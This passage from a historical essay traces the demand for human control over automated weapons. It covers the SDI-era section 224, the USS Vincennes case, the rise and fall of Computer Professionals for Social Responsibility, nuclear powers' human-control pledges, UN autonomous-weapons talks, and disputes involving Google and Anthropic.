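There is better evidence that the Pentagon had not worked out how to keep the promise. Dale Seastrom, who managed SDI work at the contractor Ford Aerospace, told the newspaper that to his knowledge "virtually no work has been done" on how people would control the system. His company was paying for a prototype control centre with its own money, partly to find out whether a person could switch on the defence in time for the boost phase.

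In *Innovative Science and Technology (IST) in Support of SDI BM/C3*, Balko, Albini and colleagues (1988) reached a similar conclusion for the SDI organisation. They worked at or advised the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the Pentagon, and held a two-day workshop on battle management ten days before section 224 became law. Speakers repeatedly emphasised the operator's central position, but Balko and colleagues found the operator's role "inadequately explored". Engineers had models of the machines, but nobody had a model they could combine with these to show how a person performs with uncertain and delayed information. Balko and colleagues recommended testing different human roles in simulations. They also thought some tasks planned for people were so well defined that it might seem wise to give them to an algorithm. Their report came out eight months after the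 law, but it still defined command and control as including "human oversight, if any".

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised system that tracks aircraft by radar and helps the crew direct missiles at them. The captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire because he believed the airliner was an attacking F-14 fighter.

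Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who directed a project on SDI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applied the case to section 224 within weeks. In his account, the ship's computers classified the aircraft as probably hostile, and the captain simply accepted that classification. He argued in *Man in Loop Can Only Be as Flawless as Computers* that the commander of a space defence would be in a worse position. The targets would be beyond the curve of the Earth, so the commander would have only his screens to go by and no way to second-guess the computers. His main job would be to tell them to open fire.

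Zimmerman also described how such an error might spread. A computer might mistake a Soviet satellite's radio transmission for a first shot at the American defences. The commander would approve a response, and American weapons would start destroying Soviet satellites. Soviet computers would report this as the start of an attack, and a Soviet commander would rely on them just as heavily. One side would then probably launch its nuclear missiles. Several things would have to go wrong in succession, and both countries would need working defences in space. But a person approves the firing at each stage, so a rule like section 224 would not stop the escalation.

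The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and released by the Pentagon that August, contradicted Zimmerman's account of the computers. The ship's recordings showed that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner, which was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one associated it with a code used by Iranian F-14s. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the inquiry attributed the errors largely to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The design of the displays did not help, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so a crew member had to read it off a smaller display and report it.

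Zimmerman was therefore wrong about what the machine had done, but his conclusion does not depend on that error. Rogers had full formal authority over the missiles, but he could not see the aircraft and acted on information that had come through the computer and then through his crew. To make an effective decision rather than a merely formal one, he needed information good enough to judge when to refuse, and time to use it. The correct altitude was available on his ship, but he did not get it. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat, nearly eight times as long as a commander would have had under the SDI timeline.

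In 1980 people caught the computer's mistake because they could call another command post and check separate sensors. On the Vincennes, the computer's data were correct and the crew made the mistake. Supporters of automation could reasonably cite the case against the human-authority norm, but an automatic system might still have fired. The airliner's course and code suggested a civilian flight but did not prove it, because a fighter can transmit a civilian code too, and someone would still have had to write the rule for when to shoot. The case does weaken the assumption that a person's approval is a safeguard by itself. Section 224 requires the approval but nothing that would make it informed, such as a second kind of sensor, a minimum time to decide or a display designed for someone under stress.

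### Section 224 in the current Code

Congress has had several chances to remove section 224. In 1993 it amended the preceding section, on transfers of military technology, to reflect the end of the Soviet Union. In 1996 it repealed other limits on missile defence from the same period, including another section of the 1987 act that had prohibited deployment without specific authorisation. Both times it kept the requirement for a human decision, either deliberately or because nobody considered it.

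The 1987 requirement appears to be still in force, although the August 2025 text of the U.S. Code's *Title 10* no longer prints the sentence in full. A note to section 4205, which deals with budget documents for weapons, summarises it in the past tense, saying that it "prohibited" the government from supporting such systems. The note records no repeal, although several neighbouring notes do. Another copy, the U.S. Code's *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget*, includes the repeals that Congress made in December 2025, and section 224 is not among them. Editors can shorten a law in a note without repealing it, which only Congress can do, and the original sentence has no expiry date.

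The law also seems to apply to Golden Dome, because the plans include boost-phase interceptors in orbit. The rule itself covers strategic defence in general. Only the heading of section 224 mentions SDI, though a government lawyer could argue from that heading that the rule ended with the programme.

Enforcing Section 224 would be harder. It has no exceptions or waivers, unlike the section on foreign contracts, but it also requires no report or certification and sets no penalty. A citizen who sued for fear of an accidental war would probably meet the same objection as Johnson, that everyone shares the danger equally. Congress has used stronger methods to enforce other requirements. According to the Progressive Policy Institute's *The Good the Bad and the Ugly in the NDAA* (2025), the defence act of December 2025 withheld travel and other funds until the Pentagon delivered an overdue independent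 study of missile defence in space.

### Golden Dome legislation

That act contained three sections on Golden Dome, according to Federal Budget IQ's *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*. One changed the national missile defence policy, one required a report on the system's design and budget, and one banned private or subscription-based interception. The policy, in the U.S. Code's *Chapter 551*, calls for a "next-generation missile defense shield" and does not mention a human decision.

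The ban on private interception comes closer to requiring a human decision. *Title 10, §5516* of the U.S. Code makes the decision to engage a target "an inherently governmental function" that only federal officers, federal employees or members of the armed forces may perform. The rule covers targeting and launch authorisation, and it is not limited to the early phases of flight. Congress was almost certainly thinking of contractors, since the rest of the section is about who owns the system and how the government pays for it. A literal reading would also forbid computers to do any targeting, and no modern missile defence could work without that. A service member who sets the rules for an automatic system in advance could probably satisfy the requirement.

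Other proposals have not become law. The U.S. Senate's *GOLDEN DOME Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Sullivan and Cramer, would require a missile defence strategy with "a clear human chain of command". This would establish who is responsible for the system but would not require anyone to approve its firing. PolicySoup's *S. 2142 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still with the Armed Services Committee. A broader Senate bill, summarised in PolicyRisk's *S4784*, would require the Defense Department to adopt rules on testing and human oversight before it developed or fielded weapons that use AI.

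General Michael Guetlein, the officer in charge of Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as a threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, report his remarks and support the programme, but expect that nobody will have time to decide on each shot. Section 224 never required a decision on each shot, but it would matter if the wartime setting allowed the system to fire the first one. On the strict reading of the 1987 sentence, no agency may even develop such a setting, while on the looser reading an officer makes the human decision by selecting it. The orbiting interceptors do not yet exist, as Scoles (2026) notes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, so the Pentagon can still choose between the two readings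 before building them.

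## The growth, change of purpose and closure of CPSR

When section 224 became law in December 1987, CPSR was close to its largest size. According to Finn and DuPont, it had 21 chapters and 3,100 dues-paying members in 1988–89. Membership then fell to 2,100 in 1991 and 1,800 in 1995.

### Chapters and money

The Palo Alto chapter set the national agenda in the early years, but every chapter could choose its own projects. Members did not have to agree on politics, which helped CPSR build a broad alliance against nuclear war but also made the group hard to steer. As early as 1983, Peter Hubbard of the San Jose chapter complained to the newsletter of a drift away from "the nuclear issue" and asked the editors to define the group's focus. Co-founder Severo Ornstein came to think the loose structure was a mistake, because computer people are not spread evenly across the country and small chapters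 would not hold together.

By the late 1980s CPSR had working groups on several subjects besides war. One dealt with computers in the workplace, including workers' privacy and safety. Other groups promoted participatory design, a Scandinavian practice that gives workers a say in designing the systems they will use. CPSR also joined a successful campaign to make Sematech, a chip-making consortium partly funded by the Pentagon, consult environmental groups and labour unions.

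CPSR relied on foundation grants and members' dues. An undated CPSR leaflet, apparently from the early 1990s, put the cost of serving a member at $75 a year but let people join for $50 or $20. If every member had paid $75, dues would have brought in about $232,000 a year from 3,100 members and about $157,000 from 2,100. The actual income from dues must have been lower, and it had to support a national office, a newsletter and later a second office in Washington.

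### Three crises

In February 1991 CPSR's president, Eric Roberts, a research scientist at Digital Equipment Corporation, emailed the members about crises in the group's programme, finances and activist base. He wrote that each had lasted so long that "crisis" no longer seemed the right word.

The end of the Cold War most directly hurt CPSR's programme on the reliability of military computers. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which had published CPSR's critique of Strategic Computing, moved its Doomsday Clock from six minutes before midnight to ten in 1990, and to seventeen in 1991. The missiles and their warning systems were still in place, so CPSR's technical argument was as sound as before, but fewer people felt threatened enough to listen. CPSR's leaders disagreed about whether to continue the programme, take up several causes or close the organisation. Jeff Johnson, a board member,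 wanted to revive the programme. He thought it was wrong to assume that world events had ended people's interest in computers that control critical systems, especially military ones.

The financial crisis is harder to attribute to the Cold War's end. Foundations had stopped giving, and at one point CPSR risked being unable to pay its staff. Roberts was already describing "the most serious fiscal crisis we have had since our founding" in the newsletter for autumn 1989, when the Berlin Wall fell, so the trouble must have started earlier, when membership was at or near its peak. Relations between Washington and Moscow had been improving for some time, which may have contributed, but Finn and DuPont do not establish why the foundations withdrew.

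Many founding members became less active or left, and CPSR lost about a third of its members within three years. Gary Chapman, its executive director since 1985, announced that he was moving away to start a project on peaceful technology policy, and CPSR could not afford to replace him immediately. The doctors' group on which CPSR had modelled itself faced a similar loss of urgency, which suggests that CPSR did not cause all of its own difficulties. Robert Wesley, a Californian member of the doctors' group, insisted in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Grow Complacent* (1990) that the end of the nuclear threat was a perception and "not the reality".

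### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's grant

In July 1990 Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, and John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead, announced the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which would defend free speech and other civil liberties on computer networks. Government raids on suspected hackers had prompted them to start it. In one case, the Secret Service seized the equipment of Steve Jackson, a games publisher in Texas, who then had to lay off nearly half his staff.

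EFF immediately gave CPSR $275,000 over two years, the largest donation in CPSR's history, and CPSR had to spend it on its Computing and Civil Liberties Project. The grant was worth $137,500 a year, not much less than 2,100 members would have brought in if all had paid full dues. The terms appear in EFF's *New Foundation Established to Encourage Computer-Based Communications Policies* (1990), together with CPSR's press release, which gives the group's membership as "over 20,000", probably a misprint for "over 2,000".

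CPSR had taken up civil liberties well before the Cold War ended or EFF offered any money. It traced the project to 1985, when President Reagan tried to restrict access to government computer systems through new powers to classify information. Chapman remembered it starting more by accident, when he and Ornstein wanted more variety in the newsletter and people kept sending them good articles on civil liberties. Both accounts may be true.

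The grant changed the balance of CPSR's work. Its autumn 1990 newsletter was mostly Barlow's essay on hackers and the police, EFF's mission statement and EFF's legal analysis, and had hardly anything on CPSR's older subjects. Barlow also gave a major address at CPSR's annual meeting that October. In its own newsletter, EFF (1990) announced that it was paying for a series of CPSR policy meetings in Washington. The first, planned for February 1991, would discuss free speech on computer networks and police searches of electronic bulletin boards.

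Some of CPSR's best-known members objected before a leadership retreat that same month. Terry Winograd, a former president, wrote that most of the civil liberties work was coming from "lawyers, not computer professionals", and that their arguments were legal and social, not technical. He thought his own professional knowledge had little to do with it, and believed the same was true of most members. He suggested dividing CPSR into a civil liberties organisation and a "left-wing computer-professional community". Ornstein likewise saw no way to argue that "CPSR's expertise qualifies it" to work on most of the underlying problems. Lucy Suchman, whose complaint was more general, had long felt that people alternately used "drift" and "development" to describe CPSR's course.

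Winograd and Ornstein were applying the rule that had given CPSR its authority in the 1980s, that its members should speak in public about what they knew as computer professionals. But that rule would have excluded Joseph Weizenbaum's argument from principle, which did not depend on technical knowledge, yet CPSR had given him its annual award in 1988. Roberts also had a reasonable case for the new work. When EFF announced the grant, he said there was too much misinformation about how computer networks operate, which could lead to "terribly misguided public policy". Computer professionals could correct that misinformation, though they had no special authority on what the Constitution protects.

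### What the civil liberties work achieved

CPSR's clearest success came before the grant. The FBI wanted to expand the National Crime Information Center, its central database of criminal records, and add a feature for tracking people's movements, even those of people not charged with a crime. CPSR warned that the database threatened privacy and was unreliable enough to flag the wrong people. Shortly after CPSR reported on the plan in 1988, the FBI announced that it would drop the tracking feature. Finn and DuPont write in their main text that the bureau dropped the whole system, but the message from Roberts quoted in their note mentions only the tracking. Roberts also said that CPSR had received public credit for the decision. The campaign is therefore better evidence of CPSR's influence than its achievements against weapons, where officials could usually point to other reasons for changing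 course.

The reliability argument may have worked better against the FBI because the agency could give up one feature and keep its database. Accepting CPSR's argument about launch on warning would have meant giving up an option that the Pentagon considered a deterrent. Errors in police records were also common enough to find and count, while a mistaken nuclear launch had never happened.

Marc Rotenberg, whom CPSR had hired partly for his skill in dealing with officials, directed its Washington office. The office lobbied directly, although the group's early guidelines had ruled out lobbying for particular bills. CPSR representatives testified to Congress on privacy and computer crime, and a House subcommittee followed their recommendations on amendments to the computer crime law. When the Clinton administration planned a national information network, CPSR argued that the plan focused too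 narrowly on economic benefits, and Rotenberg handed CPSR's report to Vice President Gore. Lobbying got results, but it sometimes committed CPSR to positions its members had not agreed on.

CPSR also helped to build organisations that outlasted it. In 1991 it started the Computers, Freedom and Privacy conference, which ran until 2015, and received a $5,000 grant to organise the first meeting of Privacy International, now a charity in London. Rotenberg, David Banisar and David Sobel founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in April 1994. According to History of Information's *Banisar, Rotenberg & Sobel Found the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC)*, it began as a joint project of CPSR and the Fund for Constitutional Government. Banisar sent EPIC's announcement, *New Privacy Center Established* (1994), from a CPSR email address. Within about a year of EPIC's founding,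 CPSR had spent EFF's money, and Rotenberg, its ablest lobbyist, was running the new organisation.

### From opposing technologies to improving them

Finn and DuPont interpret these years as a shift in CPSR's view of technology from "substantivism" to "instrumentalism", terms they borrow from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg. Substantivism is the view that a technology carries its own values and shapes the society that uses it, so people may have to refuse it. Instrumentalism is the view that technology is a means that good design can direct towards good ends. In Finn and DuPont's account, the early CPSR was substantivist because it wanted to limit what computers did in war, while the later CPSR was instrumentalist and shared much of Silicon Valley's optimism. They also think the early arguments took more courage, because members risked contracts and careers to make them, and that the later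 approach left CPSR poorly placed to resist the computer industry's growing power.

Several of CPSR's later positions fit this interpretation. In 1991 it sponsored a meeting on encryption with EFF and RSA Data Security, then the largest company selling the technology, and an accompanying statement called for privacy tools that would also "strengthen economic competitiveness". In its plan for the national network, CPSR asked for both public services and an open market in content. The winners of its annual award changed in a similar way. The first three were David Parnas, Weizenbaum and Daniel McCracken, all critics of military computing. In the second half of the 1990s CPSR honoured the inventor of an email encryption program, the engineers who set the Internet's standards and the free software movement.

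The change was less complete than Finn and DuPont's two terms suggest. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had not opposed artificial intelligence as such in their critique of Strategic Computing, and CPSR's interest in participatory design, which aims to improve systems, dates from the 1980s. CPSR also continued to oppose some technologies. In 1990, soon after accepting Kapor's money, it publicly criticised a database of consumers and businesses that Lotus was developing. In 2001 it gave its award to two critics of missile defence, the former TRW engineer Nira Schwartz and the physicist Theodore Postol, for exposing false test results.

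Winograd, Ornstein and Suchman still held their earlier views in 1991, but many of the original activists had left CPSR, and the newcomers and the main donor cared about other things. So it is also misleading to say that the group changed its mind. Finn and DuPont acknowledge that their account may be unfamiliar to the people who lived through it.

### West Germany and Britain

Computer professionals in West Germany faced a more immediate danger than the Americans, because in 1983 NATO was preparing to station new nuclear missiles in their country. Millions of people protested. That summer computer scientists began collecting signatures for a declaration against "programmed nuclear war", and several thousand computing specialists eventually signed it. Five professors of computing, physics and law also took the matter to the Federal Constitutional Court. Hügel (2012) describes their case in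 *Atomkrieg aus Versehen* ("Nuclear War by Accident").

The professors objected to their government's part in a NATO early-warning and decision system on West German soil. They said the system would let NATO answer a Soviet attack with nuclear missiles in the few minutes before the Soviet ones landed. A fault could cause NATO to fire when there was no attack, and Soviet retaliation would then devastate West Germany. They cited NORAD's false alarms as evidence that such a fault was likely. They argued that the government was violating their constitutional right to life, and that living under the constant threat of an unreliable system violated their dignity and freedom.

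In October 1984 the professors added an argument about the people in the system. A parliamentary inquiry into the dismissal of a general, Günter Kiessling, had found that the defence minister could not tell that a report contained false statements, although senior officials had checked it. The professors asked whether a warning system might deceive a minister or an American president in the same way. The example suited their argument because the minister had kept full authority to decide but still relied on what his staff gave him.

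The German judges refused to hear the case. They held that a danger counts as a violation of rights only if a court can say something definite about its size and probability. This danger depended largely on a foreign state's decisions and on changing world politics, and the judges knew of no reliable way to assess it in advance. Clifford Johnson's second suit had failed partly because everyone shared the danger equally, whereas the German judges wanted a better estimate of the danger. Campaigners could hardly supply that estimate, since nobody could calculate the chance of an unforeseen failure.

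The movement's lasting organisation was the Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility, known as FIfF. Its members founded it in Bonn on 2 June 1984 and modelled it on CPSR, which Weizenbaum and Borning represented at the founding. According to Streibl (2009), in *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V.*, the founders wanted to investigate and publicise military uses of computing and propose alternatives. They also intended to work on automation, unemployment and state surveillance.

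Surveillance was already a major issue in West Germany. In December 1983 the same Constitutional Court had stopped a planned national census and recognised a right to control information about oneself. As with CPSR and the FBI, critics of computing had more success over personal data than over weapons. Each citizen receives a census form, so the judges could see who was affected without estimating the chance of a war.

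FIfF broadened its work as CPSR did. *Die Würde der Menschen ist unverNETZbar* (Schaaf, 1990) contains the proceedings of its 1989 conference. The title is a pun on computer networks and the constitution's promise that human dignity is inviolable. At a meeting in 1994, FIfF's members took some credit for several universities now teaching computing and society as part of the subject. There is no good evidence that the group changed West German defence policy.

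British computing professionals also had groups, including Electronics for Peace and Computing and Social Responsibility, but neither is known to have changed government policy. The country's best-known anti-nuclear march had gone to the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment at Aldermaston, which had some of Britain's most advanced computers. Finn and DuPont mention the march as an example of the links between computing and the peace movement, but its organisers were peace activists protesting against nuclear weapons.

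FIfF still has about 700 members, and its fortieth-anniversary memorandum, *Informatiker:innen für Frieden*, calls the connection between computing and arms a central theme. FIfF's survival suggests that taking up privacy and working conditions did not by itself force CPSR to drop weapons as an issue or to close.

### Dissolution in 2013

CPSR continued for almost two decades after EPIC's founding. Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025) describes CPSR's rise to international prominence in the 1990s, with branches in at least 30 countries. This is compatible with the falling membership if most branches were small. They would also have worsened the problem Ornstein had seen in the American chapters.

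Doug Schuler, a longtime member, announced on 7 May 2013 that CPSR had dissolved. In *CPSR dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award* (2013), he wrote that the age of participatory membership organisations was apparently over, though he doubted that this was a good thing. He added that hundreds or even thousands of other groups now worked on the misuse of computers by governments and companies. CPSR had helped to start some of the most successful ones, including EPIC and Privacy International, but these two concentrated on privacy and did not take over its campaign on weapons. Schuler thought that CPSR's original concerns about artificial intelligence in battle management and launch on warning were "probably still pertinent", and he had no doubt that the spread of cheap drones was a pertinent concern.

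## Later demands for human control of nuclear launch and weapons

In April 2013, two weeks before Doug Schuler announced CPSR's dissolution, a coalition of human rights and disarmament groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Over the next thirteen years, governments also began to endorse the norm of human authority over weapons. Most nuclear-armed states now say that people will control the use of their nuclear weapons, but they have not turned these statements into a treaty.

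### What the nuclear powers have promised

In 2021 a commission Congress had set up to study artificial intelligence and national security recommended that key states affirm a policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes this recommendation and collects later government statements. Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI.

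In summer 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They did so in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper for the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Read literally, the promise covers warning systems that only inform leaders as well as systems that launch missiles. The three governments also said they had procedures to give leaders "sufficient time" to gather information and consider what to do in a crisis, but did not say how many minutes would be sufficient. Brian Cantwell Smith and Alan Borning had worried in the 1980s about whether leaders would have enough time.

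The Biden administration repeated the American part of the promise in its nuclear policy review of October 2022, which called for a human "in the loop" for all these critical actions. In May 2026 the Trump administration reported that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The newer wording no longer refers to every critical action, so one person somewhere in the process might satisfy it. But it may just be a shorter statement of the same policy, and the Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation.

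Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point.

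This promise is narrower than the one from 2022 because it covers only the decision. A computer could still judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, leaving a president to say yes or no. In a November 2025 white paper, China added that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons must be under human control. However, someone could take responsibility in advance and then let a machine act. The rule that Benjamin Kuipers proposed in 1976 had the same weakness.

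Russia told the 2026 review conference that people play "a decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons and that its highest leaders keep strict oversight. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". Pakistan has said that it supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it, though its statement is more an endorsement than a description of how its own forces work.

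The Arms Control Association lists no such promise from the remaining two nuclear states, Israel and North Korea. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to control them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces instead provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a computer or officers with standing orders would carry out the strike, but neither would need the leader's approval at the time.

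None of the promises from the other seven rules out launch on warning, because a president who fires missiles five minutes after a computer reports an attack has kept human control over the decision, at least formally.

### An American law and a vote at the United Nations

Congress endorsed a version of the principle in its defence authorisation act for 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* declares it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" certain nuclear safeguards. One is the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Another is checking messages from those in command, which matters because a false order could be as dangerous as a false warning.

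Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes section 1638 as the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command and as a guarantee of human control. Encode, an advocacy group, worked with the armed services committees to develop the section, so it had reason to stress the section's importance. The executive branch had already announced a broader policy in 2022, and section 1638 contains no ban, reporting duty or penalty. Section 224, the 1987 law on missile defence, does contain a ban, so American law still restricts automation more firmly for some interceptors than for nuclear missiles.

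In its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain voluntarily how they apply those policies.

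Much of the resolution's reasoning is the reliability argument. The Assembly was concerned that AI might malfunction, be hacked or produce "hallucinations", meaning plausible but false outputs. It also mentioned automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too readily, and feared that AI could leave less time to respond. Secretary-General António Guterres was closer to the argument from principle when he told the Security Council that September, "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm." *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the speech and notes that the resolution was the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command.

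The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. Six of these nine countries have nuclear weapons, out of nine nuclear-armed countries in total, and they include the three that made the 2022 joint promise. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) calls it unsurprising that all nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained.

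Some states that voted against the resolution could still have supported human control. The Assembly had also called complete nuclear disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use, and it wanted governments to explain arrangements they normally keep secret. Some states may have objected to these parts, or to taking instructions from the Assembly at all. The United States voted against a separate resolution on military AI in general, saying that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. It had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. Klare connects the change to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI.

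The critical states for this norm are the nine with nuclear weapons, and they prefer to make their own promises in their own words. The 118 votes exceed the threshold of about a third of states at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm cascade to become possible, but a country without nuclear weapons gives up nothing by demanding that others keep people in charge of theirs.

The same division appeared in December 2026 at the first review conference of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The treaty's 75 member states called on the nuclear powers to ensure human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear powers boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

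### Why nobody can check the promises

A government can withdraw a declaration at any time, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding. Even a binding rule would need definitions. The Arms Control Association finds only a "broad but loose consensus" among the nuclear powers, with no agreed definitions or limits on AI in nuclear operations and no active talks on enforcing the principle.

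Its fact sheet distinguishes a human "in the loop", whose approval the weapon needs, from one "on the loop", who has only a veto. Most of the national statements refer only to "human control", which could mean either.

Verification would also be much harder than under Cold War arms control treaties, when satellites and inspectors could count launchers. To check a promise of human control, inspectors would need to see warning software and launch procedures, which are among a state's best-kept secrets. Engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. Even an observer inside a command post might watch an officer approve a launch without learning whether the officer had judged the evidence or merely accepted the computer's conclusion. In the USS Vincennes case, investigators needed the ship's recordings to determine the basis for the captain's approval.

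The declarations may still have some effect because they give officials and legislators a standard to cite against proposals for automatic launch. A government that adopted such a proposal would have to explain why it had changed its mind. Finnemore and Sikkink treat that obligation to explain as a sign that a norm exists. It is weaker evidence that the norm would hold if a government came to believe that automation gave its enemy an advantage.

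### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. It required weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not require a human in the loop for every weapon. An autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets on its own once activated, generally needed senior officials' approval before development and again before use. The directive exempted some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. A revision in January 2023 clarified the review process and added the department's ethical principles for AI, but kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

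The word "appropriate" lets the department demand close control of one weapon and very little of another. A practical reason for this flexibility is that a ship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. But it also means that the directive limits how the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons more than it limits what the weapons may do. The Pentagon can revise the directive without asking Congress.

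The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2014 governments began discussing these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that the General Assembly opened another forum in December 2024 by calling for informal consultations in New York the following year.

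Guterres wanted governments to start negotiating a binding agreement by 2026. That August, Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for legally binding rules, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). In September, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which could lead to treaty talks. Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. A Geneva group that funds work on the issue also named India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

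Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, but did not succeed. On 21 November 2026 the Geneva conference agreed to keep talking for two more years and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty. In Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), campaigners blame the outcome largely on Russia, which, like the United States, wants fewer limits on developing such weapons.

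Russia accepts human control as an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but opposes writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements on the grounds that the term has no clear definition in international law. This objection is fair, but it is a more persuasive reason to negotiate a definition than to avoid one, and the text of September 2026 shows that governments can agree on some definitions.

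Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum, as the campaign against land mines did in the 1990s. They would probably get stronger rules, but the countries most advanced in autonomous weapons might not join, just as nuclear-armed countries have not joined the nuclear ban treaty. Delay is also a risk, because armed forces will find it harder to give up weapons they already rely on. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already appeared in a few conflicts, though they were not yet widespread.

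Nine days after the Geneva conference ended, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader demand. In the news release *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he calls on nations to draw "a line in the sand" and agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, and the release does not mention nuclear or autonomous weapons. Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. One of the compact's four aims is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

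Applied to weapons, that aim would put a human on the loop but not necessarily in it. Burnham's proposal thus covers more systems than the human-authority norm but may require less. The G20 is a promising forum for the proposal because it includes six of the nine nuclear powers.

### Technology workers and AI companies

In 2018 employees at Google objected to the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. Several thousand signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, stating their belief that Google "should not be in the business of war". Some resigned. Google had answered that its software only flagged images for people to review and did not make decisions. The employees were not satisfied, because better information could still help someone kill a target.

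That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. This came faster than CPSR's results against the Strategic Computing Initiative. The employees had an advantage over academic critics in the 1980s because Google needed scarce engineers and earned little of its income from the Pentagon. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025.

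By 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, was making the objection itself. It already supplied the Pentagon and did not oppose military work in general. In February the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use the models in these ways, but that a supplier should not dictate what the armed forces may lawfully do. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, after which Anthropic went to court.

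Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but conceded that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. This argument would have done little to reassure Weizenbaum, since better models would remove the objection. David Parnas took a similar position to Amodei's in 1985, when he objected to one untrustworthy system but not to defence work in general.

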